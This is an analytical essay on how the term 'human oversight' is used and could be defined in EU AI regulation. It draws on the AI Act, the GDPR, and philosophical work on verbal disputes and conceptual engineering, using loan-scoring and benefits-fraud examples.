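# What "human oversight" should mean in AI regulation

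## What human oversight terms mean and where the law uses them

Human oversight is the legal term for people monitoring an artificial intelligence (AI) system and stepping in to reduce its risks. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers. European data protection law uses a related idea, human involvement, to determine which automated decisions give people special rights. Diplomats negotiating over autonomous weapons speak of "meaningful human control", and companies selling AI products promise customers a "human in the loop".

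People use the various terms for human oversight interchangeably but disagree about what the human should do: approve every output, monitor the system and stop it if necessary, hear complaints afterwards, or reduce the number of harmful decisions. Two officials can therefore both favour human oversight and want different arrangements. Sometimes they disagree only about wording, but the choice of term can also determine whether an organisation has broken the law or whether a rejected loan applicant can demand that a person review the application.

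### The vocabulary in plain words

Suppose a bank uses software to score loan applications. A loan officer is in the loop if every score goes to the officer, who must decide before the bank lends or refuses, because a human then has to act before the system's output takes effect. The officer is on the loop if the software sends out decisions by itself while the officer monitors them and can halt or reverse them. People are out of the loop if the decisions go out and nobody is in a position to change them.

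Everyday usage is much looser than these strict senses. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) quote a typical definition of "human in the loop" that covers any approach with human input in the decision process "at some level". They judge it too vague to mean anything in practice. It would arguably cover someone who labelled the training data two years earlier.

"Human oversight" is broader than "in the loop" in the strict sense, because it also includes people on the loop. "Meaningful human control" comes from the weapons debate, where it means enough control for people to be responsible for what a system does, though states have not agreed on the details. "Meaningful human involvement" is used in data protection to distinguish a human decision from one made by a machine alone. In both phrases, "meaningful" is meant to exclude rubber-stamping, the routine approval of outputs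 without independent judgement, but neither phrase specifies how much judgement is enough.

In Verfassungsblog's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (2025), the legal scholars Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto distinguish oversight, intervention and review in EU law by when each involves a human. Under the AI Act, oversight takes place while the system operates. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), intervention is a backup for people affected by an automated decision. Review comes later. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, software may take down a post, and qualified staff need to get involved only if the user complains. Schwemer and Koivisto suggest that lawmakers gather these scattered provisions and define each term clearly enough for other statutes to rely on.

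### From a control circuit to a figure of speech

The "loop" in "human in the loop" originally meant a real control circuit. Wilson and colleagues trace the term to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, whose work on remotely operated machines distinguished direct teleoperation, in which a person steers throughout, from supervisory control. In a machine that runs itself, a sensor measures the surroundings, a controller works out a response, and an actuator such as a motor carries it out. This changes the surroundings, which the sensor then measures again. Sheridan's diagram extends the circuit to a human operator, who can monitor the machine, operate it or reprogram it. The operator is part of the loop because they receive readings from the machine and send instructions back to it.

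Research on aircraft and other complex systems used "the loop" more loosely. Engineers at the time still treated control and monitoring as separate functions that a designer could automate independently. But when Endsley and Kiris wrote in 1995 about the poor performance of operators who were "out of the loop", Wilson and colleagues take them to have meant mainly a loop of information, in which the operators had lost track of what the system was doing. Writers on military, aviation and vehicle systems then came to use "on the loop" for someone who could intervene but did not have to.

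When "in the loop" is applied to decision software, little of the original feedback loop remains. A loan score draws on many sources, and the outcome does not ordinarily flow back to each of them, so there is no feedback path for the loan officer to be part of. The phrase keeps its colloquial sense, in which keeping a colleague in the loop means keeping that colleague informed, normally without expecting any action. It can therefore describe someone who is only kept informed, although it originally described a person whose instructions moved a machine.

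Wilson and colleagues are right that software like the bank's has no analogue of Sheridan's loop, but they go slightly too far in saying the same of decision systems in general. An AI agent that acts, reads the result and acts again does have such a loop. Wilson and colleagues also make an exception for interactive machine learning, in which people's corrections improve a model over repeated rounds. That loop is real, but its purpose is to train the model, and a person who corrects a model in training is not overseeing any decision it later makes about a borrower.

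### The AI Act: a duty without a definition

The AI Act divides the work of oversight between the provider and the deployer. The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. In the example, a software firm would be the provider and the bank would be the deployer.

Article 14 is about how the provider builds the system. In the official wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 requires a design, including suitable interface tools, that lets people "effectively" oversee the system while it is in use. Paragraph 2 gives the aim, which is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights", both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. Paragraph 3 ties the measures to the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. The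 provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. Under paragraph 4, the system must reach the deployer in a form that enables the overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

- (a) understand its capacities and limitations properly and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong;
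- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide in a particular case not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or something similar.

The deployer's duty is much shorter. Article 26(2) (European Commission, *Article 26*) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority" and the necessary support. Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources for oversight.

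Most of this wording concerns what overseers are able to do. Paragraph 4 does not require them to ever override an output, or require their overrides to improve the results. Overseers can also be aware of automation bias without resisting it. Article 26(2) does not specify what overseers must be competent to do.

Article 14 also does not generally settle whether the human belongs in the loop or on it. It includes both the power to disregard an output, which suits a loan officer who decides each case, and a stop button, which suits one who watches a dashboard. The exception is paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for instance from camera images. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, which puts both of them in the loop in the strict sense. This rule does not apply in policing,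 migration, border control and asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The European Commission's *Article 3* page lists the Act's 68 definitions, which include "deep fake", "informed consent" and "floating-point operation" but not "human oversight". The closest thing to a definition is the aim in Article 14(2), which does not fully match the powers in Article 14(4). If the bank's officers had all five powers but never caught an error, the arrangement would satisfy the list of powers, but it is hard to see how it would have served the aim of reducing risk.

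Technical standards may fill part of the gap. European standardisation organisations adopt "harmonised standards" at the Commission's request to support EU legislation. Once the EU's Official Journal lists such a standard, authorities must presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The experts who draft the standard for Article 14 will therefore strongly influence what "effectively" comes to mean.

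Slow progress on standards is also one reason the oversight duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July 2026, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU safety legislation in Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

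The amending law did not change the text of Articles 14 and 26 or add a definition of oversight, but it made two related changes. Companies now have to take measures that support AI literacy among their staff, rather than ensure a sufficient level of it, so the requirement for competent overseers depends more on Article 26(2). The Commission's future guidelines on applying the Act, which already had to cover Article 14, must now also cover Article 26.

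### The GDPR and the word "solely"

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, takes a different approach. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused loan is a standard example.

There are three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must include suitable safeguards.

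All of this depends on whether a decision is "solely" automated, but the article sets no threshold for how much a human must contribute before it no longer is. Regulators and courts have had to work one out, which led to the test of meaningful human involvement. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office, for example, insists that human input must be meaningful, but Wilson and colleagues observe that academic papers, suppliers' promotional material and deployed systems rarely make clear how to achieve this.

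The wording of Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed turning the right into a provision on when automated decisions are permissible, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. The digital rights network EDRi reported that an early draft from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, appeared to drop this change, and welcomed the move in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Council settled its position on the wider package of data protection changes on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026). The current Article 22 stays in force unless the Council and the European Parliament adopt an amendment.

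### Oversight as a duty, involvement as an exemption

Articles 14 and 26(2) of the AI Act make oversight a duty, so an organisation that fails to provide it breaks the law. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, human involvement works as an exemption, because the rule covers automated decisions only if no human takes a sufficient part in them. The AI Act also contains a rule of this second kind. Article 26(10) bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects on someone "based solely on the output" of a system that identifies people from recorded images, but that particular bar no longer applies once a human takes part in the decision.

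A low standard for oversight does harm in both settings, but in different ways. Suppose a glance and a click are enough, and the bank's officer confirms several hundred scores a day. Under the duty, the bank complies with little effort and the applicant gets little protection, because the officer will approve most of the system's errors. But the bank is still subject to the Act, so it must monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk of the kind the Act covers. An inspector can still ask whether the officer had the competence and authority that Article 26(2) requires.

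Under the exemption, the same click takes the decision out of Article 22. The bank gets this exemption whether or not the officer's click improves any decision, so an applicant whose case received only a nominal review can lose the right under that article to have a person intervene and to contest the outcome.

Wilson and colleagues point to the same incentive in the AI Liability Directive, a proposal on compensation for harm from AI that the Commission withdrew in 2025. The proposal did not cover systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to describe their products as having a human in the loop without being more explicit. However, Wilson and colleagues overstate the gap in the GDPR when they suggest that it does not protect people outside Article 22. Its general rules still apply to them, including the right of access to their own data. They lose the safeguards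 specific to automated decisions and the guaranteed right to information about the logic behind those decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act partly makes up for this with a right to an explanation of certain high-risk decisions, which applies even when a human was involved.

A stricter standard for human oversight also affects the two kinds of rule differently. If a duty requires more than people can deliver, the bank is either in breach or has to give up the software. If an exemption requires that much, more decisions count as automated and more applicants keep their safeguards, but the bank can still use the software wherever one of the three exceptions applies. Lawmakers can therefore be strict about who escapes Article 22, but they would need to take much more care before being as strict in Article 14.

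The same loan officer can also pass one test and fail the other. An officer on the loop, with a dashboard and the power to halt the system or reverse its decisions, may be what Article 14 calls for. But each decision the officer leaves alone is made without human involvement, and would normally still count as solely automated under Article 22. An officer in the loop might weigh each application carefully but be unable to stop the system or to spot a fault that shows up only across hundreds of cases. Those decisions fall outside Article 22, but the system still falls short of Article 14.

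## How to tell a dispute about words from a dispute about safety

Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag claims that look fraudulent. A caseworker approves or rejects each flag, and the office stops a payment only if she approves the flag. She cannot switch the software off. She reviews 300 flags in a 7.5-hour day, which leaves 90 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. Two inspectors, Novak and Reyes, read the same records. Novak concludes that this is human oversight, but Reyes disagrees.

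They may disagree about the facts, such as how many wrong flags a person can spot in 90 seconds. A measurement could settle that. They may disagree about how much care the office owes to people whose payments it stops, and neither a measurement nor a definition would settle that. Or they may agree about all of this and merely use "human oversight" differently, in which case a definition could settle the dispute. Philosophers have developed some fairly simple ways to tell these disagreements apart.

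### Barring the word

William James gave a well-known example of a verbal dispute. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves too, so that the trunk always stays between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left. Once people separate the two meanings, they have nothing left to dispute about the man or the squirrel.

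In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute over a sentence verbal when it arises wholly from a disagreement about the meaning of some expression in that sentence. If a disagreement about something else also contributes, the dispute is partly verbal. The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive one between another, depending on what each pair already agrees on. Chalmers also describes verbal agreement, in which people accept the same sentence but mean different things by it, as two ministers might when they sign the same declaration in favour of human oversight.

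Chalmers recommends a "method of elimination" for testing whether a dispute is about words. Asking people to define their terms is unreliable, because most people cannot define most of the words they use. Instead, the parties stop using the contested word and its undisputed synonyms, then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and they can argue about the new sentence. Otherwise, the dispute was probably wholly verbal. If the new sentence contains another suspect word, they stop using that word too.

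Novak and Reyes would have to stop using "human oversight", and probably "supervision", "control" and "in the loop" as well. Reyes might then say that the caseworker misses most of the wrong flags, and Novak that she catches most of them. The office can check by planting flags it knows are wrong. Suppose the check suggests that 30 of a day's 300 flags are wrong and that she rejects 6 of them. Then 24 people a day lose money they are entitled to.

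Chalmers offers a rough test for whether the disagreement about missed flags is part of the disagreement about oversight. It is if reasonable parties who came to agree on whether the new sentence is true would then agree on the old one too. If Novak hears the result and says "then it isn't oversight", the inspectors were arguing about a fact. If Novak instead replies that it is still oversight, because no payment stops without the caseworker's approval, their dispute about oversight did not depend on the error rate.

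They can try again with another sentence, such as "The office should not stop anyone's payment after a 90-second look." If they disagree about that, their disagreement is moral and political, and studying the caseworker further will not settle it. A disagreement about how a court would read the AI Act does not count, because it bears on their dispute only through the meaning of the word. Chalmers describes a similar case in which two people argue over whether Pluto is a planet. If both accept the president of the astronomical society as the judge of what "planet" means, they may really disagree about who the president is, but not about the solar system.

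The method can fail when a language has too few words. Someone whose only moral word was "good" could not state a moral disagreement, even a real one, without using it. The inspectors, however, can talk about minutes, case files, wrong decisions and money. If they find nothing to disagree about in those terms, they were almost certainly arguing about a word.

### Numbering the senses

For disputes about what something is, Chalmers has a variant that he calls the subscript gambit. The parties give each definition its own numbered version of the word, then ask whether they still disagree about anything when they use the numbered words. In the debate on free will, freedom₁ might be the ability to do what one wants and freedom₂ the ability to be the ultimate origin of one's choices. People who agree about who has each kind of freedom may still disagree about whether moral responsibility requires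 freedom₂, which is a better question than their original one.

Let oversight₁ mean that a person must approve each output before it takes effect, and oversight₂ that a person examines each output well enough to catch most errors. Both inspectors can agree that the caseworker provides oversight₁ and, once they have seen the results of the check, that she does not provide oversight₂. They may still disagree about whether oversight₁ is enough to justify stopping someone's payment, whether the office must pay for oversight₂, and which of the two the AI Act requires.

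The numbers remove ambiguity, which is different from vagueness. A word is ambiguous if it has separate meanings, as "bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, and a speaker removes the ambiguity by saying which one they mean. A word is vague if a single meaning has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because there are people it wouldn't be wrong to call tall, or to decline to, even when everyone knows their exact height.

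"Human oversight" is both ambiguous and vague. It is ambiguous because it can mean oversight₁ or oversight₂, and oversight₂ is itself vague because it leaves open how closely the caseworker must look. Two seconds is plainly too short to examine a claim and half an hour is plainly enough for a simple one, but no fact about the caseworker determines exactly where between them looking becomes examining. A regulator who wants a sharp line has to choose a precisification, one of the admissible ways to make a vague term exact.

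Such a choice affects staffing. If the regulator required at least five minutes for each flag, one caseworker could deal with 90 a day, and the office would need more than three people to do the work that one does now. A minimum time would not remove the ambiguity, however. A caseworker who sees only a risk score and cannot open the claimant's file provides only oversight₁, however long she spends on each flag. Lawmakers also sometimes have good reason to leave a term vague on purpose.

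### Arguing about a word that matters

Chalmers considers many verbal disputes pointless, but makes an exception for cases in which something depends on the word. Whether someone has broken a law or kept a contract can depend on what a term covers. Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" also have moral connotations, so it matters which acts people apply them to. "Human oversight" matters in both ways. If the caseworker's approvals count as oversight, the office may have met a legal duty, and it can also reassure the public with a phrase that sounds protective.

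Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, explain how an argument of this kind can look like one about facts. In their example, Oscar and Callie have both tasted the chili they are cooking. Oscar says it is spicy and Callie says it is not. They agree on how it tastes, and there is no settled standard of spiciness that either could get wrong. But cooks tend to stop adding spice once everyone calls a dish spicy, so the label affects what goes into the pot. Plunkett and Sundell call this a metalinguistic negotiation, in which each speaker uses the word in a particular way to promote that use, usually without saying so.

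They distinguish negotiating how a word should be used from exchanging information about how it is already used. If a visitor asks what counts as tall in some country and a local points to a man and says "he's tall", the local is reporting a standard. Someone who disagreed could simply be mistaken about it. Negotiations over usage also don't require words like "tall" or "spicy", whose standards shift with the context. For example, people who know all about the racehorse Secretariat's speed and victories can still argue over whether he was an athlete.

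By this account, Novak's "This is human oversight" may be a proposal that the legal term should cover arrangements like the office's. The sign of this is that the inspectors agree on everything they can say without the term but keep arguing, knowing that the answer has consequences. In that case, neither more facts about the office nor a dictionary will help. The inspectors need to compare what would happen to claimants, caseworkers and the office under each legal use of the term.

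Novak and Reyes would probably object that they are trying to find the correct reading of the law, not negotiating one, and each accepts that a judgment or a better argument could prove them wrong. This objection is right where the text and the case law already settle what a term covers. There, the inspectors are like people who disagree about what the local standard of tallness is. But the AI Act does not define human oversight, so part of its meaning is still open. When inspectors interpret that part, they help to make the standard they claim to report, even though legal reasoning limits which readings they can defend.

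### Replacing an inexact concept

Once people know that they are choosing a meaning, they need some way to choose well. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), used the name "explication" for replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one, and set four requirements for the replacement:

- similarity: people can use it in most of the cases in which they used the old concept, although Carnap allowed considerable differences;
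- exactness: it has precise rules of use;
- fruitfulness: scientists can state many general laws with it;
- simplicity: it is as simple as the other three requirements permit.

Carnap's example was "fish", which in older everyday usage included whales. The zoologists' concept excludes them. It is less similar to the older concept, but zoologists can say far more that is true of everything it covers.

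A five-minute minimum for each flag would be exact, simple, and reasonably similar to what people mean by looking at a case. It is harder to say whether it would be fruitful, since we don't define oversight to discover laws of nature. Sally Haslanger's work on gender and race suggests a more suitable standard. She asked what we want these concepts for, and recommended the definitions that best serve that purpose. Her purpose was fighting injustice, but the same question can be asked about any concept.

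In *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023) give engineers a procedure for choosing a definition. Engineers first use a concept's history or typical cases to find out what it currently does for the people who use it. They then ask whether that function is worth keeping. Finally, they look for the definition that best serves the chosen function, which may be existing, borrowed from another field or new. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven warn that a new phrase made of familiar words can be mistaken for an established concept before anyone has worked out its meaning. "Meaningful human control" seems to be such a phrase.

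Philosophers now call this sort of work conceptual engineering. Hopster and Löhr (2023), in *Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology*, argue that it often aims to adapt concepts to new circumstances, including new technology, so it need not assume that the old concept was bad. Oversight fits this description quite well. A foreman who watches one machine can usually see when it goes wrong, so nobody there needs to separate being present from noticing errors. The distinction matters for the caseworker, who is present for all 300 decisions but misses most of the errors.

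### Responsibility and control as test cases

Himmelreich and Köhler (2022), in *Responsible AI Through Conceptual Engineering*, apply the method to the "responsibility gap", the worry that an AI system may cause harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen, and that nobody is responsible for. The argument is that people are responsible only for what they control, and the system's independence takes control away from them. It also holds that the system cannot be responsible, because it is not a moral agent.

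Himmelreich and Köhler show that the conclusion depends on choices about concepts. If responsibility requires only supervision, for example, a human supervisor can be responsible and the gap closes. They do not claim to have solved the problem. They propose to judge each definition of responsibility by how well it serves the purposes for which people use the concept, and list six:

- keeping a moral record of a person's conduct;
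- identifying who must explain what happened;
- teaching and communicating moral norms;
- determining what people deserve;
- giving people incentives to behave well;
- determining who must compensate the victim.

This guards against closing the gap simply by declaring somebody responsible. In the benefits office, the agency can compensate a claimant and a manager can explain the staffing, but it would be unfair to blame the caseworker for errors that nobody could catch at her pace. A definition that made her solely responsible would nominally fill the gap but serve most of the six purposes badly.

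A definition of control can also determine how engineers build a machine. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven compare two definitions from the debate on autonomous weapons. Robert Sparrow's argument against such weapons assumes that a person controls an outcome only if they can causally influence it. An autonomous weapon that acts without human intervention fails this test however well it works. Johannes Himmelreich proposed that a commander has control over an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would occur if they gave the order and would not occur if they did not. A weapon could pass Himmelreich's test if engineers made it follow orders reliably enough.

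Similarly, on the usual engineering definition, a driver using adaptive cruise control still has control as long as they are physically able to intervene. Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues (2022), in *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering*, object that a driver may be able to intervene without knowing how to do so appropriately. They prefer a definition that requires the system to respond to the relevant people's reasons. By the engineering definition, the caseworker controls every decision because she can reject any flag, whether or not she knows enough to reject the right ones.

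These papers test definitions against imagined cases and moral judgements. They do not show that people who adopt the new definition build safer systems or assign responsibility more fairly. Van de Poel (2025), in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, suggests adding a stage in which people try out a new concept and revise it based on the results. Published descriptions of such projects typically leave that stage out.

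### Two objections to redefining terms

P. F. Strawson objected to Carnap in 1963 that replacing an ordinary concept with an exact one changes the subject, and so doesn't help someone who is puzzled by the original. A claimant might make the same complaint about oversight if she asked whether a human being had considered her case and the office replied with an error rate.

Critics have also said that meaningful human control changes the subject. Veluwenkamp and colleagues reply that, for autonomous systems, people should care about control because of its link to responsibility, so any definition that preserves this link is still about control. They argue that meaningful human control preserves it best. They accept that some projects do change the subject, and that this can be useful if the new concept fills a need.

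The reply works if everyone agrees on the purpose of oversight. But people want several things from oversight, so a definition written for one purpose may well fail to address what someone else wanted. The claimant's complaint is fair if she asked for a hearing and the office answered a question about accuracy. The best protection against this is to state the purpose before proposing the definition, so that people can object to the purpose itself.

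Another difficulty, which Herman Cappelen raised in *Fixing Language* (2018), is that nobody controls what words mean. Meanings depend on a long history of use by many people, and a philosopher's proposal is unlikely to change them. Koch (2020) replies in *There is no dilemma for conceptual engineering* that changing meanings is no less feasible than other normative projects people already pursue. This defence is modest because many of those projects fail.

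Lawmakers have a better answer, because a statute can define a term for its own purposes. The AI Act already does this for other terms, and the EU could add a definition of human oversight. Inspectors and courts would then have to apply it, whatever the words meant elsewhere. This is a strong answer to Cappelen, but it has three limits. First, the definition would not stop a company from advertising a "human in the loop", which is a different phrase in a different setting. Second, it would contain other words, such as "competent" or "effective", that someone would have to interpret. Third, people tend to read a familiar expression in its familiar sense even when they know that the law defines it. English judges sometimes openly let a word's ordinary meaning influence how they read its statutory definition.

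Cappelen's objection has more force against some concepts than others. Van de Poel calls a concept specific if people use it in a particular practice for a limited, well-described purpose, and generic if they use it in many practices or for many purposes, though the difference is one of degree. "Control" is generic, since engineers, voters and moral philosophers all need it for different things, while "meaningful human control" is specific. Generic concepts are harder to redesign because they have no single purpose to design for, they connect with many other concepts, and no expert group controls their use. Van de Poel adds that a government in a liberal democracy would overstep its authority if it tried to redesign a generic concept for everybody.

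The history of brain death shows how a narrower approach can succeed. Once mechanical ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after all brain activity had stopped, doctors needed to know how to treat such patients and when they could remove organs for transplantation. According to van de Poel, the Harvard committee that took up the problem introduced the term "brain death" for these medical decisions without trying to settle what life and death are. Doctors soon adopted the term.

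On this account, a statute should define human oversight for particular AI systems and leave "control" and "responsibility" undefined. But "human oversight" may itself be generic, since Van de Poel counts a concept as generic if it lacks a well-described purpose, even if people use it in only one setting. Lawmakers will have trouble defining human oversight until they decide what it is for or give different names to arrangements with different purposes.

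### What oversight is for

Article 14 of the AI Act mentions risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and includes the power to stop a system. The philosophers' work on control adds responsibility. Together these suggest four goals, and each leads to a different question about the caseworker.

| Goal | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Catching errors | Does she reject the wrong flags? | She rejects 6 of 30. |
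| Protecting rights | Does someone with the power to decide consider the claimant's circumstances? | This is doubtful at 90 seconds a case. |
| Assigning responsibility | Can someone fairly answer for a wrongly stopped payment? | She made the decision, but the office set her pace. |
| Keeping AI stoppable | Can she halt the software if it goes wrong? | She can reject single flags but cannot switch it off. |

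Novak and Reyes could accept every answer in the table and still disagree about which goals the law should pursue in a benefits office and how much money each goal is worth. They can argue about those remaining questions without using the word "oversight".

The goals can also conflict. Suppose a trial showed that the hurried caseworker rejects so many correct flags that the software would make fewer mistakes without her. An office that cared only about errors would remove her. One that cared about rights might keep her and give her fewer cases, since claimants may be entitled to a hearing by a person, even one less accurate than the software. An office worried about losing control of the software would not gain much either way, and should give someone the ability to turn it off.

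### Four criteria for a definition

Carnap's requirements were for scientific concepts, and no fish tries to qualify as a fish in order to avoid a fine. Organisations do have reasons to meet a legal definition as cheaply as they can. Adapting Carnap's requirements and Haslanger's question to that situation gives four criteria for judging a definition of human oversight:

1. Does it track the goal? Arrangements that meet the definition should usually achieve what the oversight is for, and arrangements that fail it should usually not. This takes the place of fruitfulness.
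2. Can someone check it? An inspector should be able to tell, from evidence that an office can realistically produce, whether the arrangement meets the definition. This covers exactness and most of what matters about simplicity.
3. Is it hard to satisfy emptily? An organisation should not be able to meet the definition by adding a person who makes no difference to the goal.
4. Is it close enough to existing use? Courts, staff and the public should recognise the result as human oversight. Otherwise they will misread it or, as Strawson feared, find that it answers a question they did not ask.

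A definition can do well on one criterion and badly on another. Oversight₁ is easy to check, because the office's records show whether a person approved each flag, and it is close to what many people mean by the term. It is also very easy to satisfy without any real review. Oversight₂ matches the goal of catching errors almost by definition, but an inspector can check it only if somebody knows which flags were wrong, and in fraud cases that may take months to establish. The five-minute rule is easy to check with a clock, but the caseworker could satisfy it by leaving each file open without reading it.

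If the criteria conflict, the first should usually carry the most weight, because checking an arrangement that does not serve its goal has little value. The third deserves extra weight where human involvement triggers an exemption, because involvement in name only then deprives the claimant of safeguards.

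## Defining oversight by the human's role in the decision process

A definition by causal role specifies what a person's action does in the decision process, regardless of how well the person does it. Oversight₁, the approval of every output, is defined this way. A person can fill a role without doing anything useful in it, but a careful account of roles explains why it matters whether the person is in the loop or on the loop.

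### Gates and switches

The most careful account comes from Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. They set aside the picture of a person standing inside or beside a loop and ask what would happen to the decision without that person. In simplified form, they give three definitions:

1. A human in the loop is someone without whose contribution the process cannot effectively produce a decision.
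2. A human on the loop is someone whom the process does not need in order to produce decisions by default, but who can intervene to prevent, change or override a decision or the process itself.
3. A human overseer is someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the system consciously and intervene if necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially.

Baum and Laux compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. The default is whatever happens when nobody outside the process steps in. "Decision" here also covers predictions and recommendations. The first two definitions describe a causal position, which a person has or lacks regardless of their formal role, and only the third sets a standard.

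Baum and Laux count a person who clicks "approve" 300 times a day without reading anything as in the loop. The software may already have worked out the answer, but the answer has no effect until the person clicks, and the word "effectively" in the first definition is meant to cover this case. A compulsory sign-off therefore keeps a person in the loop however routine it becomes, though whether that person exercises any judgement is a separate question.

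Someone who watches decisions has a different role from an approver, because the decisions take effect unless the watcher steps in. The outcome of every case depends on the approver, but it depends on the watcher only when they intervene. Watching is still useful because the watcher would have stopped a bad decision.

The first definition should refer to whoever fills the role, not to a particular person. Otherwise, if any of five caseworkers can approve a flag, none of them counts as a gate, because the office could manage without any one of them.

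### A step that the usual scale hides

Engineers have long described automation by degree. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different extent. The paper's ten-level scale for decisions runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human.

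At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion and then acts. On the scale, this is one of nine steps, no bigger than the step from offering several options to offering one, but Baum and Laux consider it a change of kind. At levels 1 to 5, nothing happens unless a person acts or approves, whereas from level 6 upwards the computer acts without needing approval and a person can at most stop it.

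Aviation researchers had already named the gate "management by consent" and the switch "management by exception". In *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, respondents strongly preferred consent, and most often gave control as the reason. They moved towards management by exception when time was short, the workload was high or the task was not critical. The survey shows that people who work with automation notice the difference and have reasons for preferring one or the other, though it does not show that consent is safer.

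### What the distinction is good for

The two roles differ most when the human doesn't act. Suppose the benefits office replaced the caseworker's approval with a veto, so that payments stop at the end of the day unless she objects. On an ordinary day this might change nothing, because she would reject the same flags as before.

If she is ill and nobody replaces her, no payments stop under the approval rule. This protects the 30 people flagged wrongly, but the office also keeps paying the 270 claims flagged correctly. Under the veto rule, all 300 payments stop, including the 30 that should not. Which outcome is worse depends on how easily the office can recover money from a fraudster or make up for a missed payment to someone who needed it for rent. An approval rule is the better choice where a wrong action does more harm than a delay, which is not the case for an emergency brake.

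Inspectors can also check the human's causal role easily. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive studies of whether oversight is effective. Checking causal role is at the less demanding end, since an inspector can put a test claim through the system, tell staff to leave it alone, and see whether a decision goes out.

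Baum and Laux's scheme does not assume any theory of moral responsibility, so a lawyer and an engineer who disagree about who is to blame for an error can still agree on who was able to stop it.

### When a correction can come

People on the loop can intervene at different times. In synchronous oversight, they can act before a particular decision takes effect, like an operator with a live dashboard and a stop button. In asynchronous oversight, they review decisions later, for example in a weekly audit, and change how the system handles future cases. Baum and Laux add an anticipatory mode, in which people set limits before the system acts and revise them based on experience. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) develops that mode for AI agents.

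Review is synchronous if the reviewer can still change a decision before it takes effect, however much time has passed. Baum and Laux therefore class review as synchronous with a delay when an office holds back a day's decisions for review as a batch. Their account of sign-offs suggests also asking whether the batch can go out without the reviewer's approval. The reviewer is a switch if the batch goes out at six o'clock whether or not the review is finished, but a gate, and not on the loop at all, if the batch waits for approval.

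*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) studied a real case of asynchronous oversight. For three months, eight tutors on a university statistics course each gave feedback on at least five anonymised conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant. The students had already read the assistant's answers, so the feedback could only improve later ones. The project used the feedback to update the assistant just once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work made any difference.

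Faas and colleagues classify the tutors as on the loop, which seems right. But the second definition requires only that some intervention could change the process, so it covers both a reviewer whose corrections take effect every evening and one whose corrections take effect once a term.

Appeals are harder to classify as synchronous or asynchronous. If a claimant complains and an official restores the payment two weeks later, the oversight is not synchronous, because the original decision had already taken effect. It also doesn't match asynchronous correction as Baum and Laux describe it, which changes future decisions rather than past ones. Article 14(4) of the AI Act includes the power to "reverse" an output, so a scheme meant to help apply the Act should have a clear place for such reversals.

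### Why Baum and Laux put the overseer on the loop

Baum and Laux conclude from these definitions that human oversight is always a form of the on-the-loop role. To oversee a process is to supervise it, monitor it and intervene in it, and they take this to require a position outside the process. Someone who must act for the process to work, such as by approving a decision, is part of the process. That person may also be an overseer, but giving the approval is not what makes them one.

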